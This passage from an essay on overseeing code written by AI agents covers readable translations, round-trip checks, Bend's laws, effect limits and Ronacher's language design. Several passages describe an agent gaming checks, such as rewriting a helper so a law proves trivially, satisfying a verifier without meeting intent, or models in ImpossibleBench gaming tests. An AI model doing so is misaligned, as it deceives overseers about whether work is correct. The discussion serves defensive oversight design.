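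zkSecurity makes a better case for giving up source code. Rust's official specification is still unfinished, so in practice the Rust compiler determines what a Rust program means. The compiler is itself written in Rust, so anyone who wants a definite answer ends up looking at machine code anyway. The firm's alternative is "just assembly code and Lean", as in its experiment with Claude Code. People would read the specification instead of the program.

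### Overseeing a program that nobody can read

One option is to translate the program into something readable. SimPy's converter turns a model's output back into ordinary Python, so a developer doesn't have to see SimPy at all. Zero has worked in a similar way since version 0.3.0. Its compiler reads a binary file, and its tools produce a text version for people.

Readers then have to trust the translator. If a program sends a customer list to a stranger and a bug in the translator leaves out that line, the reviewer would approve a program that looks harmless. A good safeguard is to translate the text back and compare the result with the original. Sun and colleagues tested SimPy's converter this way, and Zero has a command that checks whether the text and the binary file still match.

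A round trip catches most mistakes but not a determined attack. An attacker who changed both directions of the translation could make one hide a line from the text and the other restore it, so the comparison would still succeed. This resembles Thompson's attack on the C compiler, and using a second, independently written translator would make such an attack much harder. A simpler solution is to compile the text that the person read. Zero's compiler used to accept the text version but no longer does.

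All this assumes a translator that follows fixed rules. A model could also describe an unreadable program in English, but its description might leave out something important. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, incomplete comments on assertions made programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

Another option is to leave the program unread and prove that it meets a readable specification. Bend, a language whose designers expect people to stop reading code, has a separate file for what it calls laws. A person declares the laws, and the agent has to prove that its program obeys them. In Bend's notation, a law for `drop_repeated` might be:

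```
law no_repeats:
  for values: List<Int>
  has_repeats(drop_repeated(values)) == False{}
```

The law requires the result to contain no repeats for every list of integers. It is easy to read, but a program that always returned an empty list would obey it. The law also relies on the function `has_repeats`, and an agent that could change this function to always return false could prove the law for any program. According to Bend's website, no AI can ever ship a line that breaks a law, but how much this guarantees depends on the law and its definitions. People therefore have to read and protect the definitions as well as the law.

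The last option is to limit what the program can do, regardless of its code. An operating system can deny a program access to the network even if nobody understands the program's machine code. These limits are often easier to get right than a full specification, because "this program never needs the network" is a simple statement. They also don't require anyone to trust the model.

But limits on effects don't ensure that a program's output is correct. A payroll program with no network access can still pay everybody the wrong amount. These limits also work poorly when a program needs the dangerous effect to do its job. A newsletter program has to read addresses and send email, so it could also email those addresses to the wrong person. A narrower limit, such as a list of approved recipients, would help.

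es617 adds that every such control is itself software, which someone could bypass or tamper with, and that a model might learn to satisfy a verifier without doing what people intended. The models in *ImpossibleBench* did something similar with tests. For this reason, a team should keep the limits, the laws and the translator where the coding agent can't edit them, and people should be able to read all three.

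### Ronacher's case for readable languages

Ronacher thinks a language for agents should make code easier for people to review. Many languages favour brevity because typing used to be laborious. Agents have made code easy to write, but they produce so much of it that understanding it has become more important. He would therefore accept longer code if it left less doubt about what the code does.

Much of what he recommends follows from the observation that agents usually work with a few files at a time and find everything else by searching for text. They do better when they can understand a piece of code without knowing the rest of the program. In Go, for example, a programmer normally writes `context.Context`, which shows which package `Context` comes from. This also helps a person reading a proposed change, who sees only part of the program too.

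He would also have functions declare what they depend on, such as the current time:

```
fn reminder_due(last_sent: Time) -> Bool
    needs { time }
```

An agent that writes a test for this function can see that it has to supply a clock, and can set the clock to a fixed date. Otherwise the test might pass today and fail next week. If a function starts to use the time, a formatting tool adds the marker to every function that calls it.

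*Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (2024) argues that people, AI agents and automatic analysis tools all have difficulty with variables that keep changing, so a single language could be designed to make reasoning easier for all three. Edmondson, by contrast, lists explicit types and declared effects among the features that humans find tedious and AI finds helpful. But these features are tedious mainly to write, so if agents write the code, people can still benefit from them while avoiding most of the tedium.

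Some of Ronacher's advice rests only on his own experience, and not all of it fits the measurements. He thinks Python's indentation causes problems for models, especially when they make small edits, but Python was the cheapest language for most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested. Those models mostly wrote short new programs, so the problem may still appear in larger files.

Longer code could also tire reviewers. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students whose agents wrote fewer lines of JavaScript understood their programs better. A type or an effect marker adds a few words to a line, and the information is probably worth the extra reading, but researchers should test this. They could, for example, plant the same errors in two versions of a program, one with the markers and one without, and see which errors reviewers find.
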